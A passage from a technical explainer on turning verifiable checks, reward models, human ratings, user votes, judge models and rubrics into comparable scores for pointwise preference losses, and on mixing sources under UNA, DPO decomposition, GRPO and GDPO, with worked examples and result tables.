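The share of tests passed is also harder to compare across problems than a full pass. If a function should report whether a number is prime, and 80 of the 100 test numbers are not prime, a program that always answers "no" earns 0.8. On a problem with more varied tests, 0.8 could describe a nearly finished solution. To correct for this, a developer can run a few trivial programs on each problem, let $t$ be the highest share any of them earns, and replace each share $u$ with $(u-t)/(1-t)$, or with 0 if that is negative. For the prime-number problem, where $t = 0.8$, a share of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

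A strict check typically errs by rejecting a correct response, which is a false negative. For example, an exact match rejects "1/2" if the stored answer is "0.5". IFEval's scoring rules give a rough idea of how common this can be. The strict rule checks the response as written, while the loose rule also accepts a response that passes after the program removes markdown emphasis or an opening or closing line. *PaTaRM* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, before any further training, satisfied 32.0% of prompts under the strict rule and 41.7% under the loose one, so the strict rule rejected almost a quarter of the responses that the loose rule accepted. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since removing a line can also hide a real violation. For Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, the difference was only 2.4 points.

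The damage depends on whether the policy has another way to pass. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer as a decimal 8% of the time and as a fraction 2% of the time, and the program accepts only decimals. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes the decimal 99.9% of the time and almost never writes the fraction. This does no harm, because the policy still answers correctly. A wrong stored answer is much worse, because the program then rejects every correct response and rewards any response that gives the same wrong answer. Developers can reduce both problems by converting answers to a standard form before matching them and by inspecting the prompts on which strong models always fail.

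Even where a program can check the answer, its verdict isn't always the best training signal. *PaTaRM*'s developers trained two policies on about 12,000 mathematics problems, once with a rule-based reward and once with scores from their own judge model:

| | Rule-based reward | PaTaRM's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Math-500 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Math-500 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
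| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 81.0 |

They suggest that the judge helps by distinguishing partly correct reasoning. False negatives in the rule could also explain some of the gap. They stopped at step 96 to save computation and don't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between scores. Take any number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score for that prompt:

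$$\sigma\Big(\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big]\Big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The predicted preference, and therefore the loss, is the same for any $c(x)$, so no amount of comparison data can determine it. A reward model that gives the two strawberry answers -1 and 2 fits the comparison as well as one that gives them 9 and 12. If both models give a muddled essay on a different topic a 5, the first scores the essay above the correct strawberry answer and the second scores it below.

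In practice, one network scores every prompt, so $c(x)$ can't be set freely for each one. A reward model's scores may therefore carry some information about which prompts have good answers. But the loss doesn't encourage this, and standard benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench can't detect it. They check whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses to the same prompt higher, and a per-prompt shift never changes that ranking.

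If every score for a prompt rises by $c(x)$, then $\beta\log Z(x)$ also rises by $c(x)$, and the target $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$ does not change. The shift is therefore harmless for a pointwise loss when the developer estimates $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the same reward model's scores on the same prompt. Quantile rewards also remove the shift. It does harm when a developer uses a single cutoff to turn the scores for different prompts into KTO labels.

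The gaps between scores have a unit, because the same gap implies the same win rate on every prompt. But the win rate measures how much annotators agree, not how much better one response is. If everyone prefers the version of an answer without a typo, the gap is large even though the typo is trivial. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and a model that predicts every label correctly can lower its loss further by widening all the gaps, so the scale depends partly on how long the model is trained.

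To prepare the scores, the developer subtracts, for each prompt, the average score of several responses from the reference policy, and then divides all scores by one number for the whole dataset. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline, by default divides by each prompt's own standard deviation instead, which discards the size of the gaps between scores. With two responses per prompt, scores of 0.80 and 0.81 become -1 and 1, and so do scores of 0.1 and 0.9. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives GRPO's formula.

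Training a reward model by regression on ratings fixes the offset of its scores for each prompt, because adding a shift $c(x)$ to its predictions for prompt $x$ changes the squared error. A prediction of 3 means that annotators would typically rate the response 3, so predictions are comparable across prompts to the extent that the ratings are.

There is little evidence on which type is more accurate. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained several 32-billion-parameter reward models on the same 21,000 comparisons. A model with a squared-error loss averaged 68.9% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, while a Bradley-Terry model averaged 71.6%. However, the dataset records how strongly annotators preferred one response to another and has no ratings of single responses. The benchmarks also don't measure comparability across prompts, which is the main reason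 to choose regression.

### Human ratings

HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA dataset behind the experiments of Wang and colleagues, has ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A pointwise loss needs a single number, and one weighting for these ratings is

$$\text{score} = 0.65\times\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\times\text{correctness} + 0.45\times\text{coherence}.$$

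The highest possible score is $4\times 1.9 = 7.6$, so dividing by 7.6 puts the result between 0 and 1. A response with ratings of 3, 4 and 4 scores 6.95, or 0.91 after division. A response with the same ratings except a 2 for correctness scores 5.35, or 0.70. Both have a helpfulness rating of 3, so using that rating alone would score them equally.

Responses may use only a small part of a score's range. If nearly every response earns a 4 for coherence, that term adds about 0.24 to nearly every score and barely changes the differences between them. Dividing by the maximum also doesn't make a 0.7 from annotators worth the same as a 0.7 from unit tests. The weights between sources determine their relative value.

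Annotators also use the scale differently. Suppose a rating is the sum of the response's quality, an offset $b_a$ for annotator $a$, and random noise. When one annotator rates two responses, the offset cancels in the difference between the ratings. In a pointwise loss, the offset remains in the target, so the probability the model learns to assign to a response depends partly on who rated it.

The obvious correction is to subtract the amount by which an annotator's average exceeds the overall average. With only a few ratings, that amount is mostly noise, so a standard statistical remedy shrinks it:

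$$\hat b_a = \frac{n_a}{n_a+k}\,\big(\text{average of annotator } a - \text{overall average}\big).$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of ratings by that annotator, and $k$ is the variance of one annotator's ratings divided by the variance of the offsets. If these variances are 1 and 0.25, then $k = 4$, and the correction for an annotator whose average is one point too high is 0.56 after five ratings and 0.96 after a hundred. This only works if responses are assigned to annotators roughly at random. An annotator who rates only advanced mathematics may have a low average because the answers are bad. Having several annotators rate each response helps whether or not the assignment is random. With three annotators, the typical offset in the average rating falls by about 40%.

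### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A thumbs-up records only that a user was satisfied and chose to vote, so it isn't equivalent to a passed check. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer often can't tell whether the reply is correct. A missing vote isn't equivalent to a score of zero either, because most users never vote.

Suppose that a reply satisfies 700 of 1,000 users, and that 2% of the satisfied users vote and 10% of the dissatisfied ones do. The reply gets 14 thumbs-ups and 30 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 32% instead of 70%. In general, if $v_+(x)$ and $v_-(x)$ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who vote, then

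$$\log\frac{P(\text{up}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{down}\mid x,y)} = \log\frac{P(\text{satisfied}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{dissatisfied}\mid x,y)} + \log\frac{v_+(x)}{v_-(x)}.$$

The last term is another per-prompt shift. A developer can remove it with two classifiers that predict the vote, one from the prompt and the response and one from the prompt alone. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's cancels the effect of voting habits and leaves a score that compares the response with the usual response to that prompt. This assumes that the decision to vote depends only on the prompt and satisfaction. If angry users are more likely to vote on long replies than on short ones, some of the bias remains.

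### Judge models

Developers who have no ratings often ask a language model for them, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as judges on 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which GPT-4 considered better. Every judge rated every response ten times, with some randomness in its output.

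Judges often changed their ratings when they rated the same response again. The most consistent judges gave a response their own most frequent rating for it 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the strongest judges gave even the worse responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

Bunched ratings produce ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5% and lower in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of pairs. On a ten-point scale, Llama's ties fell to 27.1%, but its reversed rankings rose to 11.7%, and its accuracy on the pairs it didn't tie fell slightly, from 87% to 84%.

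Girrbach and colleagues propose reading the judge's probabilities instead of its printed rating. Before the judge prints a number, it assigns a probability $p(i)$ to each rating $i$, and the probability-weighted score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p(i).$$

If a judge gives the ratings 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the probability-weighted average is 8.2. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, it is 7.8. In both cases, the judge's most likely printed rating is 8. Calculating the weighted average requires no sampling, so the score is the same every time, and exact ties are rare.

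Across ten sets of comparisons, scores based on probabilities generally matched or beat printed ratings, improving average accuracy by up to five points. However, the method failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically to rate responses, because Prometheus didn't follow the new prompts. For such judges, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations recovered much of the information.

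They also compared the judges' single ratings with those of people or GPT-4 across many prompts, a comparison that a per-prompt shift *would* affect. The strongest judges reached correlations of about 0.6, with either printed or weighted ratings. Their scores are therefore useful, but account for only about a third of the variation in the other ratings. The probability of a "yes" when the judge was asked whether a response is good did worse, because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

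### What a reference answer adds

A judge model can check a response against a known good one, which may contain facts the model lacks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate single responses from 1 to 5, with and without a reference answer written by GPT-4o. They counted a judge as correct if it gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. With the reference, average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, presumably because the reference answers contained little that was new to them.

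The details come from experiments in which the judges compared two responses, so they may not carry over exactly to single ratings. An existing prompt that included the reference answer with little guidance raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. A prompt that explained how to use the reference reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without one. Reference quality also mattered. Answers from GPT-4o improved Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 2.4 points, while answers from Tulu 2, an older 7-billion-parameter model, improved it by only 0.2.

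A reference answer gives the rating scale a fixed point on each prompt, which should make ratings easier to compare across prompts. This remains untested because Shi and colleagues measured only rankings within a prompt. The method also brings back false negatives in a milder form. Their comparison prompt discourages content beyond the reference answer, so a judge may mark down a response that is more thorough or takes a different but valid approach.

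### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall rating with a list of yes/no questions about the response, each with a weight. Rezaei and colleagues compute the score as

$$q = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. Negative weights penalize faults. With weights of 9, 5 and -4, a response that meets the first criterion and has the fault described in the third scores $(9-4)/14 = 0.36$. The highest possible score is 1, and a response that shows only faults scores below 0.

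In their data, people wrote the criteria separately for each prompt, about 10 for a general question and 18 for an expert one. A score of 0.8 means a response earned 80% of the available weight, and how hard that is depends on who wrote the rubric. RLBFF, a 2025 method from NVIDIA, instead turns human feedback into yes/no criteria, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable.

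Rubrics go wrong mostly by leaving things out. For example, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that meets it gets full marks even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and gets nothing extra for helpfully noting that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. To fill such gaps, Rezaei and colleagues have a model compare responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier one during training, and turn the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. However, the same response can then get different scores at different times, so a developer who stores scores for offline training would have to recompute them whenever the rubric changes.

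Yes/no criteria produce many ties. In *Rubric-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used one commercial model to write rubrics and another as a judge to apply them. Across a set of benchmarks, the judge ranked responses correctly 71.3% of the time when it compared both responses together and 42.1% when it scored them separately. Random guessing would get 50% on most of these benchmarks, so the 42.1% probably counts ties as errors.

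### Training a single-response judge from comparisons

Single ratings are expensive to collect and comparisons are plentiful, so several groups have used only comparisons as labels to train judges that score one response at a time. A Bradley-Terry model already learns to score single responses from comparisons, but it returns only a number. The newer judges write an assessment before they give a score.

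Song and colleagues have the judge assess the winner and loser of a pair separately, four times each. An assessment of the winner gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the loser's average, and -1 otherwise. An assessment of the loser gets 1 if its score is below the winner's average, and -1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded assessments more likely. Suppose the winner's scores are 7, 8, 6 and 8, averaging 7.25, and the loser's are 5, 7, 6 and 8, averaging 6.5. The winner's 6 and the loser's 8 each get -1, and the other six scores get 1. If annotators called the winner "much better", its scores must exceed the loser's average by more than a point to get a reward of 1.

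They trained on about 21,000 pairs, leaving out those with only a slight preference. Training raised their 32-billion-parameter judge's average score over four benchmarks from 73.8% to 77.2%. Averaging eight assessments per response raised it further to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of the best judge that reads both responses together. Much of this gain came from breaking ties, which fell from 8.2% of pairs to 0.47%.

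The scores also worked as a training reward, raising a 14-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Training on the same question collection with stored answers reached 66.6% but used four times as much data. A good judge can therefore come close to a verifiable check on questions where such a check is possible.

One version of the method used the predicted probability of the correct preference as the reward, which is closer to the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge kept widening the gap between winners' and losers' scores after it had the order right, until training collapsed. The successful versions reward only the order, or the order plus a fixed margin, so a gap of 1 between two scores no longer corresponds to any particular probability.

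*PaTaRM* uses nearly the same comparison with the other response's average, but gives a reward of 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. A constant reward of 1.3 led the 8-billion-parameter judge to collapse late in training. The judge also works from a rubric that combines general criteria with ones it writes for the prompt. Its developers trained Bradley-Terry models on the same data for comparison:

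| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

Neither type wins on both tests. When each 8B model picked the best of eight responses, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the responses. With responses from Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and the Bradley-Terry model's won 14.7%. With responses from GPT-4o-mini, the two were practically equal, at 59.9%.

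*Rubric-ARROW* trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn, keeping one fixed while it trains the other. The judge learns from the same kind of comparison with the other response's average. The writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to rank the pair correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. To reduce ties, the judge's score for each criterion is its probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". In addition to comparisons, a warm-up stage uses judgements from GPT-5-mini as labels.

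Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 73.1%, up from 69.3% after the warm-up alone. They compare this with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, which they call the strongest rubric baseline, but their results also include RIFL, another rubric method, at 71.7%. The evidence on ties is also mixed. On InfoBench, the probabilities broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, the counts were 68 and 67 out of 115, so the probabilities were no better than chance. They did, however, do far less damage than random numbers to the pairs that the judge had already ranked correctly.

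All of these judges learn from two responses to the same prompt, so they share a weakness with Bradley-Terry models, which is that adding a point to every score for one prompt doesn't change the rewards in training. A fixed scale and general criteria limit how far the scores can drift, but they don't make a 7 on one prompt equal to a 7 on another. Song and colleagues claim consistency only for ranking responses to a fixed prompt. Subtracting an average for each prompt, as with any other reward model, is safer.

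The table lists what each source provides and what it needs before it goes into a pointwise loss:

| Source | Range | Comparable across prompts? | Preparation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, instruction check | 0 or 1 | Yes, as a pass or fail | Convert answers to a standard form | Rejects correct responses in an unexpected form |
| Share of unit tests | 0 to 1 | Partly; depends on the tests | Rescale by what a trivial program earns | Little credit for fixing the last bug |
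| Bradley-Terry reward model | Any number | No | Subtract a per-prompt average; use one scale for the dataset | Measures agreement, not the size of an improvement |
| Regression reward model | Close to the rating scale | As far as the ratings are | Divide by the maximum | Repeats the annotators' habits |
| Human ratings | 0 to 4 in HelpSteer2 | Partly | Weight the attributes; correct annotator offsets | Lenient and strict annotators |
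| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 0 or 1 | No | Subtract the prompt's own log-odds | Unhappy users may vote more often |
| Judge model's rating | 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 | Partly | Weight by probability; add a reference answer | High scores and many ties |
| Rubric | At most 1 | Partly; depends on the criteria | Divide by the total positive weight | Missing criteria |
| Judge trained on comparisons | Rating or rubric scale | Not guaranteed | Average several assessments; subtract a per-prompt average | Gaps have no fixed meaning |

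## Mixing several sources in one training run

Once every source yields usable scores, a developer can combine the sources in several ways. The developer can assign each type of prompt its own source, or take a weighted sum of several scores for the same response. One score can also serve as a gate, so that a reward model's score counts only if the response passes a check. Finally, each source can have its own term in the loss.

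### One source for each type of prompt

The simplest method is routing, which uses the type of prompt to decide which source scores the response. Unit tests score programs, an answer match scores mathematics, and a reward model scores chat replies. Each response gets only one score, so there are no conflicting scores to reconcile. A pointwise loss can handle such a batch unchanged, because each term needs only a prompt, a response and a target.

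Each source's influence on the policy still depends on the scale of its scores. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a score gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, relative to the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 1 between a pass and a fail gives a factor of about 22,000, while the gap between chat replies rated 0.8 and 0.6 gives a factor of 7.4. If that seems too small, the developer can multiply all chat scores by a weight $w$, which has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w$ on chat prompts. A weight of 3 raises the factor to about 400.

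Weighting the loss, for example by multiplying the squared errors on chat prompts by 3, makes the network fit the chat targets more closely at the expense of the others, without changing any target. The weight matters only because one network has to fit all the targets at once. Adding more chat prompts to each batch has much the same effect.

Routing can still reward flawed responses, however. A program that passes every test gets the full reward even if it is unreadable, and a chat reply with an arithmetic error may still get a high score from the reward model. *Apertus 1.5* used verifiable rewards first and a judge model's scores afterwards, but a later stage can undo some of what the policy learned in an earlier one. Rewarding correctness and style together requires two scores for the same response.

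### Adding scores and adding losses

A weighted sum turns the scores into one number, $r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$, and the rest of the training is the same as for a single source. Separate loss terms look like a different method, but with squared errors they often come to the same thing. If the two sources set targets $t_1$ and $t_2$ for a response with implicit reward $s$, then

$$\lambda_1(t_1-s)^2 + \lambda_2(t_2-s)^2 = (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,(\bar t - s)^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar t = \frac{\lambda_1t_1+\lambda_2t_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

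The policy learns the weighted average of the two targets. Separate loss terms are more useful when some responses lack one of the scores, or when the losses have different forms, such as DPO for an old set of comparisons and regression for scored responses.

Computing a separate per-prompt constant for each source can give the wrong target. Suppose that $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy passes each of two checks half the time, and the checks conflict, so that every response passes exactly one. The average score is then always 0.5, so its constant is also 0.5, every target is zero, and the policy should not change. If the developer instead gives each check its own loss term and constant, each constant is 0.717 and the two targets for every response are 0.283 and -0.717. They average -0.217, which pushes every response toward 65% of its reference probability.

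This error is always in the same direction, because the average of two constants is at least as high as the constant for the average score. Combining the scores first and then computing one constant from the result avoids it. Quantile rewards need the same order, because the average of two quantile rewards usually isn't spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the standard constant doesn't apply. Ranking the combined scores restores the even spread.

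### UNA

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, propose one loss for pairs, yes/no labels and scores. With $s(x,y)$ for the implicit reward and $r(x,y)$ for the score from outside, which they call the explicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[g\big(r(x,y),\,s(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $g$ measures the mismatch between the two. For numerical scores, $g$ is the squared error, after both rewards are on a common scale. For yes/no labels, the explicit reward is 1 or 0, a function such as the sigmoid puts the implicit reward between 0 and 1, and $g$ can be either the squared error or the cross-entropy. For pairs, the loss applies $-\log\sigma$ to the difference between two implicit rewards, which is exactly DPO. UNA therefore puts three kinds of feedback under one formula, but the terms for pairs remain pairwise.

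The formula has no per-prompt constant because UNA sets $Z(x)$ to 1. Wang, Bi and colleagues point out that this is correct if the explicit reward already equals some policy's implicit reward, but scores between 0 and 1 almost never meet that condition. Such scores never give a response a target below zero, so the loss raises the probability of almost everything in the dataset. If the implicit reward goes through a sigmoid first, the loss raises the probability of responses that score above 0.5 and lowers it for those below. This changes little, since both HelpSteer2 responses from the earlier example, at 0.91 and 0.70, would still become more likely. Training on scores this way resembles supervised fine-tuning with extra emphasis on the better responses.

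That resemblance matters for the experiments because all four models were base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Wang, Bi and colleagues trained them on HelpSteer2, using the weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the score. On Mistral 7B, training on scores raised IFEval from 23.2 to 37.3, while DPO reached 26.3 and yes/no labels 26.5. Scores also did better than both on most other benchmarks. But a base model can gain a lot on IFEval by imitating good answers, and the comparison doesn't include plain supervised fine-tuning. The learning rate was also six times higher for scores than for the other methods. Wang, Bi and colleagues chose that rate by a search, so it may suit the method, but it also lets the model change more.

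They then trained on scores and yes/no labels together. The table shows how much the mix changed each result compared with scores alone, in points:

| | TruthfulQA | IFEval | HellaSwag | ARC | WinoGrande | MMLU-Pro | Math-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +9.5 | +14.0 | +2.3 | +3.2 | -0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama 8B | +0.8 | -7.5 | +1.3 | +1.2 | -0.5 | -0.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 4B | +1.0 | -2.3 | +1.5 | -2.0 | -1.3 | -0.2 | +2.1 |
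| Qwen 8B | +2.5 | +10.7 | +1.9 | -0.3 | -4.7 | -4.1 | +8.0 |

The mix did better in 17 of the 28 cases, sometimes by a large margin, and worse in 11. WinoGrande scores fell for every model. The yes/no labels came from HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with its own prompts and responses, so the mixed runs had more data as well as a second kind of feedback. Wang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would label the HelpSteer3 responses with scores in one run and with yes/no judgements in the other.

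Training on yes/no labels alone also had mixed results. On Qwen 8B, training on yes/no labels from HelpSteer2 slightly lowered the model's scores on all seven benchmarks. UNA shows that one loss can accept several kinds of feedback without training failing, but we can't tell from the experiments whether mixing them helped.

In UNA's online version, the policy generates a response, a reward model scores it, and the loss is the same squared error. Training took 6.5 hours, compared with 8 for PPO. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 10.3 on AlpacaEval before either method was applied, 10.5 after UNA, and 10.2 after PPO.

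### Splitting the DPO loss

Guo and colleagues found that DPO itself contains a pointwise part. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the training responses come from, and let

$$u(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] - \tfrac12$$

be the share of comparisons that a response would win against others from $\mu$, minus one half. They prove that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as

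$$\underbrace{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[u(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{optimizer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(s_1-s_2))\big)\Big]}_{\text{regularizer}},$$

where $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The optimizer raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers that of the others, one response at a time. The regularizer is zero when two responses have equal implicit rewards and grows as the rewards move apart.

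If $\mu$ contains only the two strawberry answers in equal shares, the correct answer B beats A and ties with itself. B's $u$ is therefore $(1+0.5)/2 - 0.5 = 0.25$, and A's is $-0.25$.

The preference labels affect only $u$, so other kinds of feedback can replace them. Guo and colleagues set $u$ to 1/2 for a yes and -1/2 for a no. For numerical scores, $u$ is the response's score minus the average score of the labeled responses to the same prompt. Pairs, yes/no labels and scores can then all be used in the same two terms.

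The regularizer doesn't depend on labels, so it can also cover unlabeled responses. Guo and colleagues treat all unlabeled responses to a prompt as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses. Both the policy and the reference policy give it a probability of almost 1, so its implicit reward is almost zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. Every labeled response then has a fixed point of comparison. If the log-probabilities of both strawberry answers drop by 10, this loss changes, while the DPO loss stays the same.

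With $\alpha$ as the weight of the regularizer, the loss for a single labeled response is lowest where

$$\sigma(s) = \frac12 + \frac{u}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 2.5$, the paper's default, the target implicit reward is 0.85 for a yes and -0.85 for a no. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, there is no finite target, and the response's log-ratio can grow without limit. The target for a yes is the same on every prompt, however easy the prompt is, so yes/no labels bring back the problem of a shared reference point. Scores avoid most of this problem because $u$ is measured from the prompt's own average.

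Guo and colleagues tested the three kinds of feedback in separate runs. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback pairs, and on yes/no labels made from the same pairs:

| | DPO | KTO | Their method, pairs | Their method, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 18.4 | 17.4 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| IFEval | 19.2 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 30.1 |

Splitting the pairs into single labels did not reduce performance here, but the method was sensitive to the balance of labels. When the researchers discarded 99% of the desirable responses in another dataset, the default $\alpha$ gave a win rate of only 5.6% and produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% they got with the full dataset. Adding a new source can shift the balance just as much, so a developer should expect to tune $\alpha$ again for each mix.

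### What the group average does in online training

In online training, the usual starting point for mixing is GRPO, the variant of PPO that uses a group's average reward as its baseline. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and every response gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

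Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. As in PPO, clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one update. If all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and, as with REINFORCE, only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient.

The group mean is closely related to the per-prompt constant. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

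$$\beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] \approx \text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta},$$

where the mean and variance are those of the rewards that the reference policy earns on the prompt. The approximation is exact for normally distributed rewards and good for other rewards when $\beta$ is large. On the prompt with a 10% pass rate, it gives 0.123 at $\beta = 2$, where the true constant is 0.126. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gives 0.19 instead of 0.247, and at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.55 instead of 0.770.

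At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy, subtracting the group mean gives the pointwise regression target without its variance term. Online training can omit this term because errors in the baseline cancel out on average, but an offline loss must include it.

In the shared objective, dividing by the group's standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying beta by that standard deviation, so each prompt gets its own beta. With a pass/fail check, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses pass and about 0.1 when 1% do, so the policy moves more freely on the prompt with the 1% pass rate.

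### Four responses, two sources

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem four times. The first two answers pass the check and the other two fail. A reward model scores the answers 2, 8, 9 and 1, so it rates the third highest even though that answer failed. The rows below the scores show the value each answer gets under different ways of combining the check results with the reward-model scores. Training makes answers with positive values more likely.

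| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Sum, minus the group mean | -2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | -4.5 |
| Each source standardized, then added | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.13 | -2.13 |
| Gate, minus the group mean | 0 | 6 | -3 | -3 |

The raw sum scores the failed third answer as high as the best one and pushes the correct first answer down. The reward model's scores span a range of 8, while the check's scores span a range of only 1, so the check has little effect on the sum.

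Standardizing each source within the group gives them equal spread. The check becomes 1, 1, -1, -1 and the reward model's scores become -0.85, 0.85, 1.13, -1.13. The third answer fails the check but now totals 0.13, almost the same as the correct first answer's 0.15. Giving the check a weight slightly above 1.13 would make the third answer's total negative, but the weight needed differs from group to group. If only one of eight answers passes, each failed answer has a standardized check score of -0.38. With equal weights, training then raises the probability of any failed answer that the reward model scores more than 0.38 standard deviations above average.

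Under the gate, a failed answer gets 0 whatever the reward model's score, and a correct answer gets 1 plus its score. The third answer falls to -3. The gate works only because the reward model's scores are positive. Bradley-Terry scores can be any number, and a correct answer with a score of -3 would get -2, less than a failed answer, so the developer has to shift the scores into a positive range first.

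### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) studies what happens when developers add several rewards together and then apply GRPO. If two responses are each scored on two checks, their totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. GRPO gives the responses advantages of -1 and 1 in both cases, although the better response passes only one check in the first case and both in the second.

Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), standardizes each reward $r_k$ within the group and adds the results:

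$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

It then standardizes the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this last step, totals of 0 and 1 give -1 and 1, and totals of 0 and 2 give -2 and 2.

GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one check scores three responses 1, 1, 0 and a second scores them 0, 0, 1. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are zero too, because the second check's standardized scores are the negatives of the first's, although Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO's advantages are nonzero here.

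In an experiment on tool use, a correctness reward ran from -3 to 3 and a format reward was 0 or 1. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a variant that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses. This variant reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format. This is probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Without the division, format has little influence even in groups where correctness is tied. Rescaling the correctness reward to run from 0 to 1 might have achieved part of GDPO's gain.

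For mathematics, the rewards were a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult competition, for three models:

| | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
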